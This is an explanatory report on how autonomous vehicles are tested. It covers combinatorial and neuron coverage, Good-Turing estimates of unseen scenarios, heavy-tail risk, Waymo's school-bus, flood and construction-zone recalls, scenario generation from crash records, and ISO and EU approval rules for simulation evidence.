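Testers cannot run every combination of values, so combinatorial testing requires only that every pair of values for any two parameters occurs in at least one run. Mühlenstädt and Bause note that most coverage arguments consider single factors or combinations of at most two or three. Cui and colleagues select runs using the WM-Cov score, which also includes pairs because failures often depend on how context and behaviour combine.

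Ten parameters with ten values each have ten billion combinations but only 4,500 pairs of values. There are 45 ways to choose two parameters, and each choice has 100 combinations of values. Every run contains 45 of these pairs, so a small test suite can cover all 4,500.

One way to build it uses arithmetic modulo 11, in which only the remainder after division by 11 counts. Number the parameters and their values from 0 to 9. For every a and b from 0 to 10, create a run in which parameter j has the value

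a × j + b (mod 11)

and replace any result of 10 with an arbitrary value from 0 to 9. For any two parameters and any two desired values, exactly one choice of a and b produces both, because 11 is a prime number. The suite therefore covers every pair in 11 × 11 = 121 runs, about one in 83 million of the possible combinations.

Suppose the car fails only when three parameters have particular values. Those parameters have 1,000 possible combinations of values, so 121 runs can cover at most 12.1% of them. The suite therefore misses at least 87.9% of the possible three-value failures, even though its pair coverage is 100%.

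| Run | Road | Sun | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dry | High | No |
| 2 | Dry | Low | Yes |
| 3 | Wet | High | Yes |
| 4 | Wet | Low | No |

These four runs contain every pair of values, but a car that overlooks pedestrians only when a low sun reflects off a wet road would still pass all four.

Adding a term in j² extends the same method to cover every triple in 11³ = 1,331 runs. At 3.6 minutes a run, the average in the AV-Fuzzer experiments, covering the pairs takes about 7 hours and the triples about 80. This is practical, but 1,331 runs contain at most 13.3% of the combinations of four values. Pair or triple coverage is a sensible minimum when testers don't know which parameters interact, but it doesn't guarantee that the tests will trigger failures that require larger combinations.

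None of these suites can test a parameter that is missing from the list. Philip Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, describes an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. Its training had apparently not included rain or construction zones, where people wear such clothes. If every simulated pedestrian had worn grey, testers could have run all ten billion combinations of speed, distance, weather and the other listed parameters without finding this fault.

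The list can also contain every object but miss how they relate. Koopman compares a person resting a hand on the pole of an ordinary stop sign with a construction worker holding a stop sign on a pole. At the ordinary sign, the car stops and drives on when the way is clear, but at the construction site it has to wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". A grid that records only whether a person, a pole and a stop sign are present puts both scenes in the same cell.

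### Does higher coverage find more failures?

*Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (2019) tested whether suites with higher situation coverage find more faults. The researchers generated between 200 and 2,500 candidate maps and selected tests to cover as many situations as possible, which gave them suites with situation coverage between about 38% and 68%. This method covered more situations than the rival method for the same computing time, but coverage correlated only weakly with the share of runs that found a fault. At 37% coverage, 71.1% of the runs already found at least one. If common situations are enough to expose most faults, adding unusual ones brings little gain, though a single simulated car is too narrow a basis for a general rule.

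A better set of tests can have lower coverage. In *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, Franco-Vivo (2025) compared simulated pedestrians ranging from ones that moved at random to ones that planned ahead. A test counted as interesting if a pedestrian entered the car's path while the car could still avoid a collision. When there were few pedestrians, those that made better decisions produced more interesting tests but covered fewer situations. This was partly because each test ended as soon as it became interesting, which left less time to cover new situations. Even so, a developer who judged the pedestrians by coverage alone would have chosen those that produced fewer interesting tests.

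Results are more favourable when testers use coverage to spread their tests evenly. *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) did this for junctions in CARLA. The framework found faults that the researchers had planted in the driving software and showed which situations had high failure rates. An even spread makes those rates easier to compare because none is based on only one or two runs. However, planted faults may be easier to find than real ones.

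Larger test suites tend to cover more and also find more failures, which is a simpler explanation for many results that favour coverage. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) raises this objection to earlier studies of neural networks and compares test sets of controlled size. Suppose one suite has 100 tests, 40% coverage and 5 failures, and another has 1,000 tests, 80% coverage and 50 failures. Coverage and failures rise together, but both suites find one failure per 20 tests, so coverage may have contributed nothing.

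### Counting neurons

Code coverage reveals little about driving software, so researchers looked for a similar measure for the neural network. Neuron coverage, introduced in 2017, is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold in at least one test. Later versions divide each neuron's output into ranges and count how many ranges the tests reach.

*DeepTest* (2017) altered images for networks that steer a car and found that neuron coverage changed with the steering angle, which suggested that coverage could measure how varied the tests were. But varied tests need not expose more errors. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) repeated an earlier study critical of neuron coverage, using an additional dataset and another method of generating test images, and confirmed its conclusion.

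More elaborate criteria also have problems. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) examines Neural Coverage (NLC), a leading criterion that measures how widely neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together. For a single neuron, NLC is the variance of its outputs. If two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two more tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, so the larger suite has less coverage.

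NLC's inventors proposed updating the value only when it rises, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. If the tests with ±10 come first, coverage stays at 100, but if those with ±5 come first, it rises only from 25 to 62.5. In experiments, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues found that reordering the same tests could lower NLC by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so a tester cannot express it as a percentage or use it to decide when to stop. The same researchers accept that it may still help a program generate varied tests.

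They report better evidence for Input Domain Coverage, which correlates strongly with finding faults. This method uses a neural network to compress the test inputs into a few features, then counts how many combinations of feature values the tests contain. Because the network learns these features from data, it may have no feature for something absent from that data.

Another disadvantage of neuron coverage for a safety argument is that an inactive neuron usually has no known meaning on the road. It therefore gives testers less guidance than an untested combination of fog and a cyclist, which they can test next.

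### Estimating what nobody has seen

A method from statistics can estimate how much a list of types leaves out. Suppose an engineer picks 1,000 encounters at random from a fleet's recordings and sorts them into types, and 40 types occur exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and developed from an idea of Alan Turing's, is

chance that the next encounter is of an unseen type ≈ types seen once / observations = 40/1,000 = 4%

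This works because the next encounter on the road is in almost the same position as one removed at random from the 1,000, provided it comes from the same kind of traffic. The removed encounter has a 40 in 1,000 chance of being the only one of its type, and so of being new to someone who had seen only the other 999.

*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the estimate's mean squared error is at most about 0.62/n for n independent observations, whatever the true probabilities are. For 1,000 observations, the typical error is no more than 2.5 percentage points. The 4% is therefore rough, but it would be hard to reconcile with a claim that the list covers 99.9% of encounters.

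Software testers use the same calculation to decide when to stop fuzzing. In an example from *STADS* (2018), the chance that the next input would reveal new behaviour was 7 in a million after 12 hours and 0.8 in a million after a day. These figures are upper limits on the chance of finding a new type of failure, since most new behaviour is harmless. Likewise, 4% is not a crash rate, because a driving system may handle most unfamiliar encounters well.

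The estimate also depends on how finely the engineer sorts the encounters. If each type specifies the exact speed, distance and cloud cover, all 1,000 encounters are unique and the estimate is 100%. If the only types are "motorway" and "other road", the estimate is probably zero. The types have to be narrow enough that success in one encounter is good evidence about others of the same type.

One example of a type is hardly enough to test or train on. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) therefore extends the calculation from unseen types to all types that occur fewer than a chosen number of times, so developers can estimate how much of real use falls under types with too few examples.

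### Why the estimate fails after an adversarial search

The argument about removing one encounter assumes that every encounter, including the next, is drawn independently from the same traffic. A fuzzer breaks this assumption because it chooses each scenario based on earlier results.

Suppose a fuzzer keeps varying a cut-in by a slow car. After 1,000 runs it has produced five types of encounter, one of them only once, so the formula puts the chance of an unseen type at 0.1%. If a third of the encounters in the ODD happen at junctions and the fuzzer tested only motorway driving, the real chance is at least 33%. A search that rewards novelty can make the estimate too high. If it discards repeats and saves 1,000 scenarios, 900 of which are the only ones of their type, the formula gives 90%, even if real traffic consists almost entirely of types already found.

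The estimate can be wrong even about the fuzzer's own next run. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) studied fuzzers for ordinary software that use feedback to choose their inputs. Such a fuzzer becomes more likely to reach a particular error as it learns, so its early runs understate the chance of finding that error later. Estimators designed for random testing systematically underestimated the risk, and a tester who relied on them might have stopped orders of magnitude too early. The paper introduces new estimators to correct for this.

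Testers still don't agree on when to stop fuzzing. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan to test one proposal, which is to wait until the number of program elements seen exactly once equals the number seen exactly twice. At that point, the fuzzer's feedback supposedly no longer distorts the estimate of how much of the program the fuzzer can reach. Even if the proposal works, the estimate will not cover what a car meets on the road.

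Developers can avoid the problem by using the fuzzer to find failures and a separate random sample of real encounters to estimate how much is still unseen. Those encounters should come from different trips, because ten cut-ins from one traffic jam are not independent.

### The heavy tail

Even with a good estimate of how much is missing, the missing types can be hard to find. Koopman's *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018) illustrates this with two imaginary worlds in which a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles on average. The surprises come from 100 types in one world and 100,000 in the other. In both worlds, the developer drives a billion miles and permanently fixes every type that occurs. The table adds to this example the expected number of types seen exactly once and the Good-Turing estimate.

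| | 100 types | 100,000 types |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between surprises of one type | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Surprises in a billion miles | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Types seen | practically all | about 1,000 (1%) |
| Types seen exactly once | almost none | about 990 |
| Chance that the next surprise is of a new type | almost zero | about 99% |
| Miles per surprise after all the fixes | far more than a million | 1.01 million |

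In the second world, a billion miles and about 1,000 successful repairs make the car only 1% better. This is the heavy-tail argument. When much of the risk comes from a huge number of very rare events, fixing the known ones leaves most of that risk in place. A mixture is more plausible than either extreme. If half the surprises come from 50 common types and half from 50,000 rare ones, the first billion miles of fixes double the distance between surprises to about 2 million miles. The second billion adds only about 1%, so a developer who extrapolated from the first improvement would greatly overestimate the second.

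The example shows what a heavy tail would do, but it can't show that real roads have one. Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" on his slide. Developers can look for signs of a heavy tail by counting how many of their surprises are new. If most are still new after hundreds of millions of miles, real roads are closer to the heavy-tailed case in the example.

The calculation also assumes that each type needs its own repair. If a car learns to stop for anything solid in its lane, one repair can deal with thousands of types, including ones nobody has seen. There is some evidence for this. After Theodoridis and colleagues trained ReCogDrive on inserted pedestrians and cars, it also reacted more often to inserted animals. But SimLingo still failed on 80% of the routes with walls after RoG-DAgger's training on corrections, so developers can't assume a repair will carry over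 to every related case.

Koopman accepts part of this objection. In the abstract of *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he writes that generalising from observed events to classes of unusual situations will help, but that cars also need to detect when they are facing a surprise. In his later essay, he adds that retraining doesn't always fix even a known problem. He also says that nobody needs to catch every rare case, only enough of them to make the remaining risk acceptable. The disagreement is therefore about how well repairs generalise, which a coverage figure does not show.

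### What coverage is good for

Supporters of coverage can accept all of this, because they don't need it to prove that no failures remain. Coverage is much better at exposing gaps in testing, which appear as empty cells, than at ruling out failures, since a full cell shows only that somebody has run at least one test there. In the German motorway data, the developer can see from the cell with 12 scenarios which recordings to look for next.

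De Gelder and colleagues recommend using coverage to decide whether to collect more data, start a campaign for a neglected part of the ODD or add categories. They also warn against treating every low figure as a defect. Some combinations, such as a cut-in on a single-lane road, hardly exist. Coverage also falls when software misses scenarios in the recordings, and it can rise when software detects scenarios that aren't there.

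Coverage also gives structure to a safety argument. A list of conditions lets a reviewer ask why fog is missing, or why the developer considered three runs in fog enough, whereas a total of 10,000 successful runs may not show whether any took place in fog. ISO 21448 therefore requires sufficient coverage of the relevant scenario space, as Betschinske and colleagues explain. It is difficult to determine how much coverage is sufficient.

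### How nine companies decide

*In the Driver's Seat* reports interviews with nine testing experts from nine companies in six countries. The experts described ways to extend coverage, such as adding road data and using AI to generate new combinations, but none reported an established method for deciding when coverage or scenario realism was sufficient.

The experts instead relied on a mixture of criteria. One compared the results with requirements set before the campaign. Two used performance and coverage measures to decide whether more testing was necessary, and two said they relied partly on engineering experience when the numbers were inconclusive. Two mentioned constraints on time and resources, which can force a team to accept less coverage or known limitations. One expert used a formal diagram to connect the evidence to the safety claims but still found it hard to define "safe enough"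 at the top of the diagram.

Two of the experts also described a saturation criterion, under which the team releases a system once they have enough data and the car keeps behaving as expected as the miles accumulate. This can detect a system that is getting worse, but it offers little protection against a heavy tail. In Koopman's example with 100,000 types, the car has about one surprise per million miles throughout the test, so its record looks stable even though 99% of the types have yet to appear.

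The sample was small, and the researchers recruited seven of the nine experts through existing contacts. They also relied on what the experts said and did not inspect the companies' records, so another company may have a better method. But the published research is consistent with what the experts said. De Gelder and colleagues leave the choice of suitable coverage thresholds to future work, and Attanayake and colleagues describe when to stop fuzzing as an open question.

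### What an honest coverage claim must state

"We covered 98% of the ODD" is impossible to check without knowing what was counted and how. A developer who wants others to rely on such a figure should state:

- **The denominator.** This means the full list of conditions or behaviours, who drew it up, the width of each parameter range and any combinations excluded as impossible.
- **The depth of combination.** A figure of 98% for single values, pairs or triples describes three very different test suites.
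- **The software version.** The claim should name the version tested and say which tests the developer repeated after each update.
- **The ODD and the date.** Roads and traffic change too, so a list drawn up for one city or year may be incomplete for the next.
- **The scenario source.** Scenarios may come from random recordings, accident reports, experts, a generator or a fuzzer. Only a random sample of real encounters supports a simple Good-Turing estimate.
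- **The test environment.** The claim should name the simulator and its version, and say which sensors and vehicle parts were real.
- **The number of valid runs per cell.** Requested scenarios that never appeared, and runs spoiled by a simulator defect, should not count.
- **The oracle and the results.** A cell can be covered by a crash, so the claim should give the failure rate and the rule that defines a failure alongside the coverage.
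- **The share of real driving in the untested cells.** The missing 2% of cells may account for one encounter in a million or one in five.
- **The known gaps.** These include the estimated chance of an unseen type, the sample behind that estimate, and what the car is supposed to do when it meets one.

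## What have deployed robotaxis failed at despite testing?

A company that finds a safety defect in a vehicle on American roads has to report it to NHTSA, with a description, a chronology and the remedy. Waymo's recall filings are therefore among the most detailed public accounts of its robotaxis' failures. Waymo owns all the cars, so a recall usually means a software update or a new limit on where they may drive. Its recalls of December 2025, May 2026 and June 2026 concern school buses, floods and road works. Any reasonable list of driving conditions would include all three, so they were foreseeable, unlike the surprises in the heavy-tail argument.

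### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has extended its stop arm, a sign that swings out from its side. In the filing for the first recall, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains why some of its cars stopped or slowed for such a bus and then drove on too early. The driving system has a feature that keeps the car from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. This feature did not cause the problem until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicts other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the system sometimes treated the car as blocking the bus and drove on to clear the path.

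Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September. The first known case came on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a bus and then kept going. In October, engineers investigated why such events had become more frequent and found the cause. The filing lists no interim restriction. Waymo validated a fix and installed it on all 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 citations related to the behaviour and no collisions.

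The violations continued. The Austin school district told CBS News that Waymo had received its 20th citation of the school year by 1 December (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). That is at least eight more than Waymo attributed to the August release, so the release probably doesn't explain them all. By late January the district had counted 23 incidents (Blad, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, 2026). Waymo had already given a different explanation for an incident in Atlanta, saying that the car had approached from an angle where the lights and stop sign were not visible (ConsumerAffairs, *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*).

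An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 had a different cause, a remote assistant's mistake. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

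The NTSB is also investigating an incident in Austin on 25 March (Audacy, *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*, 2026). On 6 November, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, because most of the reported incidents happened after it. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026).

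The fix may have helped despite this count. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while more than four months passed between the fix and the incident of 25 March. Even if the fix had halved the weekly number of incidents, the second period would have had about as many as the first, and a growing fleet would have added more. But the later incidents show that a validated fix for one cause left other causes in place.

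### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40-mile-per-hour speed limit. Waymo writes in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed". The flood swept the car into a creek, and crews recovered it four days later, according to WSOC-TV's *Recall alert* (2026). Another empty Waymo had needed rescuing from high water in the same city on 4 April.

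The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. Waymo says the vehicles slowed but did not stop for such water on higher-speed roads, and does not explain why. One possible reason is that a car stopping on a fast road may be hit from behind, so the system may have needed stronger evidence before it would stop.

As an interim measure, Waymo barred its cars from places and weather conditions with a higher risk of flooding on fast roads. This narrows the ODD, which can work even if the driving model is no better at judging water, but it depends on knowing in advance where the water will be. Traffic Technology Today reports that in early May a Waymo stalled in water on an Austin street while human drivers in the next lane got through without difficulty. Later that month, Waymo paused service in Atlanta and several Texas cities because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas, according to SFist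 (2026). These reports don't give the speed limits, so some of the later cases may fall outside the defect described in the filing.

Waymo was still developing the final fix when it filed the recall in May, and NHTSA (2026) instructed it to describe that fix in an amended report.

### Closed freeway lanes

The construction-zone recall covers 3,871 vehicles and 13 events. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo describes one event on 11 April and five on 19 April in which its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. It restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve the cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes where work was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

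The software update, which reached the last cars on 29 June, improves how the cars recognize construction zones and prioritizes those zones over other freeway hazards. It also makes a car slow down when it may already be in one. Waymo ran simulations and other tests during the pause, according to *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix*, and began offering freeway rides again on 29 July.

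The failures recurred between 1 October and 6 November, when Waymo cars entered closed lanes eight times, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese newspaper article on the company's November filings. The cars misjudged closures marked by cones, patrol vehicles or construction vehicles. Waymo tightened its operating limits on 6 November, but three more cars entered a coned-off work area on 9 November.

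Two days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the department cited incidents involving three cars in a closure near Burlingame and another car that tried to pass police vehicles slowing traffic. Waymo then suspended driverless freeway service in its other markets. On 19 November it filed a new recall over closed lanes while the permanent fix was still in development, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

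### Missing a cue or giving it the wrong priority

In the construction-zone filing, Waymo distinguishes between failing to recognise a construction zone and giving it too little priority compared with other hazards. In Phoenix, the cars did not recognise the closures. For the Bay Area, Waymo lists both causes with "and/or" between them, so readers can't tell how many of the seven cars detected the closure and entered anyway.

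The other recalls mainly concern what the software prioritized. The car in San Antonio had detected the water. The school-bus software had stopped or slowed for the bus, but then prioritized clearing its path. Research models show the same pattern. The Alpamayo models, for example, correctly described an inserted pedestrian but planned to brake too weakly.

Perception failures and planning failures need different repairs. More training images of cones and stop arms can help a model that fails to detect them, but not a planner that gives them too low a priority once they are detected. A tester can find out which repair is needed by rerunning the scenario with perfect perception, the same method used to check for faulty sensor data.

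Waymo's second November recall concerned a different weakness, in the system's memory. A car correctly stopped for an officer directing traffic at a junction, but crossing vehicles then blocked its view of him. When the junction looked clear, the car drove on and collided with another vehicle. According to Tiền Phong, Waymo found that the system had not continued to apply the officer's instruction while he was out of sight. Waymo completed the update for this on 6 November. A test in which the officer stays visible throughout would not expose this fault.

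### What a search would have had to vary

The next table works backwards from the incidents to the scenarios that could have revealed them.

| Failure | What to vary | What the oracle must detect |
|---|---|---|
| Moving off too early at a school bus | Angle of approach, length of the stop, small movements of the bus, traffic behind it | The car moves while the stop arm is out |
| Passing a bus after a wrong answer | The remote assistant's answer and how long it takes | The same |
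| Entering a flood | Depth, current, length of the flooded stretch, speed limit | The car enters water it can't safely cross |
| Ignoring a closed ramp | Position of the signs, whether the map shows the closure | The car enters the ramp |
| Driving between cones | Cone spacing, speed, a hazard in the car's own lane | The car crosses the line of cones |

None of the school-bus and construction-zone events in the filings led to a crash, so a fuzzer whose oracle checks only for collisions would have passed them all. Some oracles could even favor the wrong action. A car that waits properly for a long boarding fails DriveFuzz's immobility check unless the tester lists a stopped school bus as a legitimate reason to stand still, while a car that drives past the stop arm may not fail it.

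The simulator must also be able to reproduce the danger. DriveFuzz's "puddles" can make a car skid but can't sweep it away. To reproduce the January bus incident, a tester would have to include remote assistance in the system under test, since the wrong answer came from a person rather than the driving software.

Even the cone spacing matters in the Bay Area failure. A car 2 metres wide and 5 metres long, moving sideways at 2 metres per second, takes one second to cross a line of cones. At 25 metres per second (90 km/h), it travels 25 metres in that time, so with its own length included it needs a gap of about 30 metres to avoid touching a cone. At 10 metres per second, it needs only 15 metres. If every simulated closure had cones 15 metres apart and fast traffic, the car would always hit a cone when crossing this way, and testers would never see it enter without touching one, as happened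 on the road.

The failure may also have required a hazard in the car's own lane that made the closed lane seem like the better choice. It would then depend on at least three parameters (spacing, speed and hazard), so a test suite that covers every pair of values could still miss the dangerous combination.

### What the recalls do not show about Waymo's tests

Waymo does not publish the scenarios it runs before a release, so outsiders can't tell from a recall where its testing went wrong. Engineers may never have tested a flooded 40-mile-per-hour road, or may have tested one with water that looked or behaved unrealistically. The car may have stopped in every simulated flood because none had the combination of depth and speed that causes the failure, or because the failure is intermittent and didn't occur in those runs. It may also have failed in simulation without the oracle detecting it.

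Waymo's February announcement of its World Model included a simulated flooded cul-de-sac, so the company could already generate floods two months before the San Antonio incident. But that example wasn't set on a higher-speed road, and it doesn't show what Waymo tests before a release.

The school-bus fault first appeared with the August release, so any school-bus tests Waymo ran on that release either didn't reproduce the conditions that triggered it or didn't lead the company to hold the release back. This doesn't establish that a better search would have found the fault with a reasonable amount of testing. Waymo says it handles thousands of school-bus encounters a week, Blad reports. If the fault occurred in one of every 1,000 encounters, a tester drawing them at random would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it once. That is easy in a fast simulator, provided the simulated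 buses and traffic behave like real ones.

### How a car can be safer on average and still fail repeatedly

Waymo claims to have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes that cause injury, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, found that Waymo's crash rate in Phoenix was 76% below that of human drivers, but cautions that differences in crash reporting make the comparison difficult. The Los Angeles Times analyzed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per mile is falling (*California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, 2026). The number of accidents in Los Angeles still tripled last year as the company added cars.

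These results don't conflict with the recalls. A car can fail nearly every time it meets a rare situation without noticeably raising the crash rate, because the situation seldom occurs and not every failure ends in a crash. The 13 construction-zone events took place within 38 days, when the fleet drove some 22 million miles at about 4 million miles a week. That is 0.6 events per million miles, and none caused a collision, so they added nothing to the crash rate.

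If one entry in 100 had injured somebody, that would add 0.006 injury crashes per million miles. If human drivers had 4 per million miles and Waymo had 82% fewer, Waymo's rate would rise from 0.72 to 0.726. The reduction would still round to 82%, even though the people working behind the cones would face a serious new danger. The filings don't include the number of closures the cars handled correctly, so nobody outside Waymo can calculate the failure rate per closure or compare it with human drivers' rate.

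The 13 events also cluster on just three dates. Cars with the same software can repeat a mistake one after another when they meet the same closure, whereas one driver's distraction doesn't make the next driver distracted. The 13 events are therefore statistically closer to three independent observations, and one misread layout can send several cars into the work area in a single night.

Comparisons with human drivers also depend on how the reference driver is assumed to behave. On 23 January, a Waymo hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo says the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before hitting her, and that its model of a fully attentive driver would have hit her at about 14. This supports the claim that the car reacted well once she appeared. NHTSA is also investigating how the car is meant to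 behave near schools at drop-off time, including its speed. A reference driver who had slowed down before reaching the SUV might have avoided hitting her.

### Turning failure records into new scenarios

After a failure on the road, engineers can rebuild the event in a simulator, turn it into a logical scenario and search its variations. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (Parashar and Fan, 2026) automates the first part of this work using the crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA.

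The researchers started with 2,295 crashes and removed those whose written description the company had withheld, which left 1,911. They then kept only crashes in which both vehicles were going straight, turning left or turning right, because their simulator could easily reproduce these movements. This left 235 crashes. Each crash has a template made up of the road type, the movements of the two vehicles and whether there was a work zone. The 235 crashes covered 14 of the 25 templates the researchers allowed, and only nine of the crashes involved a work zone.

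An algorithm grouped the crashes into 20 clusters by template and description, so that rare types would not disappear among the common ones. For each cluster, a language model, GPT-5.2, did three jobs:

- It rewrote the description, leaving out irrelevant details and changing what the simulator could not reproduce.
- It converted the new description into a concrete scenario with speeds, starting gaps and a map.
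- If the first run did not end in a collision, it adjusted the scenario to bring the vehicles closer together.

Parashar and Fan ran the 20 scenarios in MetaDrive with a simple rule-based driver and report that 17 matched their templates completely. Only the four scenarios with a work zone ended in a collision on the first run. One of those four included the work zone by mistake. The driver reacted less to cones than to vehicles and often hit the cones. In 14 of the other 16 scenarios, a single adjustment reduced the smallest gap between the vehicles, in one case from 22.8 to 5.3 metres.

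This is a useful way to find starting scenarios, but it isn't evidence about Waymo's software. The rule-based driver has little in common with a robotaxi, and 20 scenarios are too few to estimate a failure rate. The link to real crashes is also weaker than the title suggests. For one cluster, the records contained no useful description, so the language model invented one. For another, the self-driving car turns left in the template but goes straight in the rewritten account.

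The larger limitation is that crash records leave out the school-bus and construction-zone failures in Waymo's filings, because they involved no crash. Even if the Bay Area cars had hit something, the filter on vehicle movements would have removed any crash recorded as a lane change. Developers also need near misses from their own monitoring, police citations, video from bus cameras and calls to remote assistance.

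Engineers then need to search well beyond the recorded event, because a fix that handles the cones of 18 May might not handle a lane closed by a patrol car. They can keep some kinds of closure out of development and use them only for the final test. If the car passes the reconstructed events but fails the held-out closures, the repair is too narrow to justify a return to the freeway.

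## What evidence from simulation do regulators and standards accept?

American regulators dealt with Waymo's failures after its cars were already carrying passengers. In the European Union, an authority must approve a driverless system before the manufacturer can sell it, and a new UN regulation takes a similar approach. Both sets of rules accept simulation as evidence, but only alongside physical tests and documents. Developers also follow voluntary industry standards, which explain in more detail how to look for hazards and argue that a system is safe.

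### Known and unknown hazards

ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without a fault, sorts scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether the driving system handles them safely.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A cut-in with a 30-metre gap that the car has passed | A cut-in with an 18-metre gap at which the car crashes |
| Unknown | An odd vehicle that nobody has tried but the car would handle | Low sun on a wet road hides a pedestrian, and nobody has tried this combination |

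Developers can reduce the number of known unsafe scenarios by improving the system or narrowing its operational design domain (ODD). They cannot list the unknown ones, so the standard calls for evidence that the remaining risk is acceptably low. Developers set a limit for that risk, derive a testing target from it, and look for new hazards through varied road driving, randomised simulation and analysis of what might cause sensor errors.

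A fuzzer helps by turning unknown unsafe scenarios into known ones, but its results don't show how many are left.

### A test process and a safety case

ISO 34502 describes a process for testing automated driving on motorways and similar roads. Developers build scenarios from disturbances to perception, such as glare, manoeuvres by other road users, and disturbances to the car's motion, such as gusts of wind. They use traffic data to decide which parameter values are reasonably foreseeable. The system should avoid every foreseeable crash that a competent and careful driver would have avoided. For a cut-in, developers test a range of gaps and speeds and compare the system's results with those of a reference driver.

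UL 4600, an American standard that Koopman helped write, is built around a safety case. The developer makes a claim, such as "the car handles cut-ins safely", and divides it into smaller claims about the sensors, the planner, the simulator and the range of distances at which cars cut in on real roads. The developer must support each smaller claim with evidence, and an independent assessor then looks for gaps in the argument. The standard also covers things a scenario test can miss, such as maintenance and remote assistance, but it sets no pass mark for driving.

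Results from an ISO 34502 campaign can serve as evidence in a UL 4600 safety case. Testers using a scenario process can still miss situations that its categories leave out, and an assessor can accept a safety case without noticing that a claim is missing.

### What the EU requires before approval

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers driverless vehicles in a predefined area, on fixed routes between hubs, and in car parks. It lists a minimum set of scenarios, some with exact limits. In a cut-in, the car must avoid a collision if the time to collision is above

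v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

when the other vehicle is more than 30 centimetres into the lane. Here v is the closing speed in metres per second. For a car with belted passengers, β is braking of 6 metres per second squared, ρ is a delay of 0.1 seconds before braking starts, and τ is the 0.3 seconds the brakes need to reach full force. The rule applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.

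Multiplying the limit by the closing speed gives the smallest gap at which the car must avoid the crash. The driving system in the earlier cut-in example brakes equally hard but takes one second to react, and the last column shows the gap it needs.

| Closing speed | Limit on time to collision | Gap at that limit | Gap the example system needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 0.71 s | 4.0 m | 8.1 m |
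| 40 km/h | 1.18 s | 13.1 m | 21.4 m |
| 60 km/h | 1.64 s | 27.3 m | 39.8 m |

The example system would fail at all three speeds. The limit at 8 metres per second is 7.3 metres, so even the 10-metre cut-in counts as avoidable, although a system with a one-second reaction time could not avoid a collision. The formula represents a reference driver with very fast reactions.

The regulation requires a car travelling at up to 60 km/h to avoid hitting a visible pedestrian who crosses at up to 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the car must slow by at least 20 km/h before impact. The car that met a pedestrian 11 metres ahead slowed from 36 to 19 km/h, so it would have fallen 3 km/h short of this requirement.

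Manufacturers must also generate their own scenarios for other foreseeable dangers and document how they did so. They need evidence for their parameter ranges, but the ranges should not be limited to values already found in databases, which allows synthetic rare cases. If the car depends on remote assistance, the scenarios must include failures of that assistance.

The authority then conducts or witnesses tests on a track and on public roads. The minimum list of tests includes cut-ins, blocked lanes, road works marked by cones and an officer's signal to stop, if they fall within the vehicle's ODD. A flooded road is not on the list, but the manufacturer must still show that the car is safe in untested conditions within the ODD. Approval cannot rest on simulation alone, and a simulated run cannot replace any of the required physical tests.

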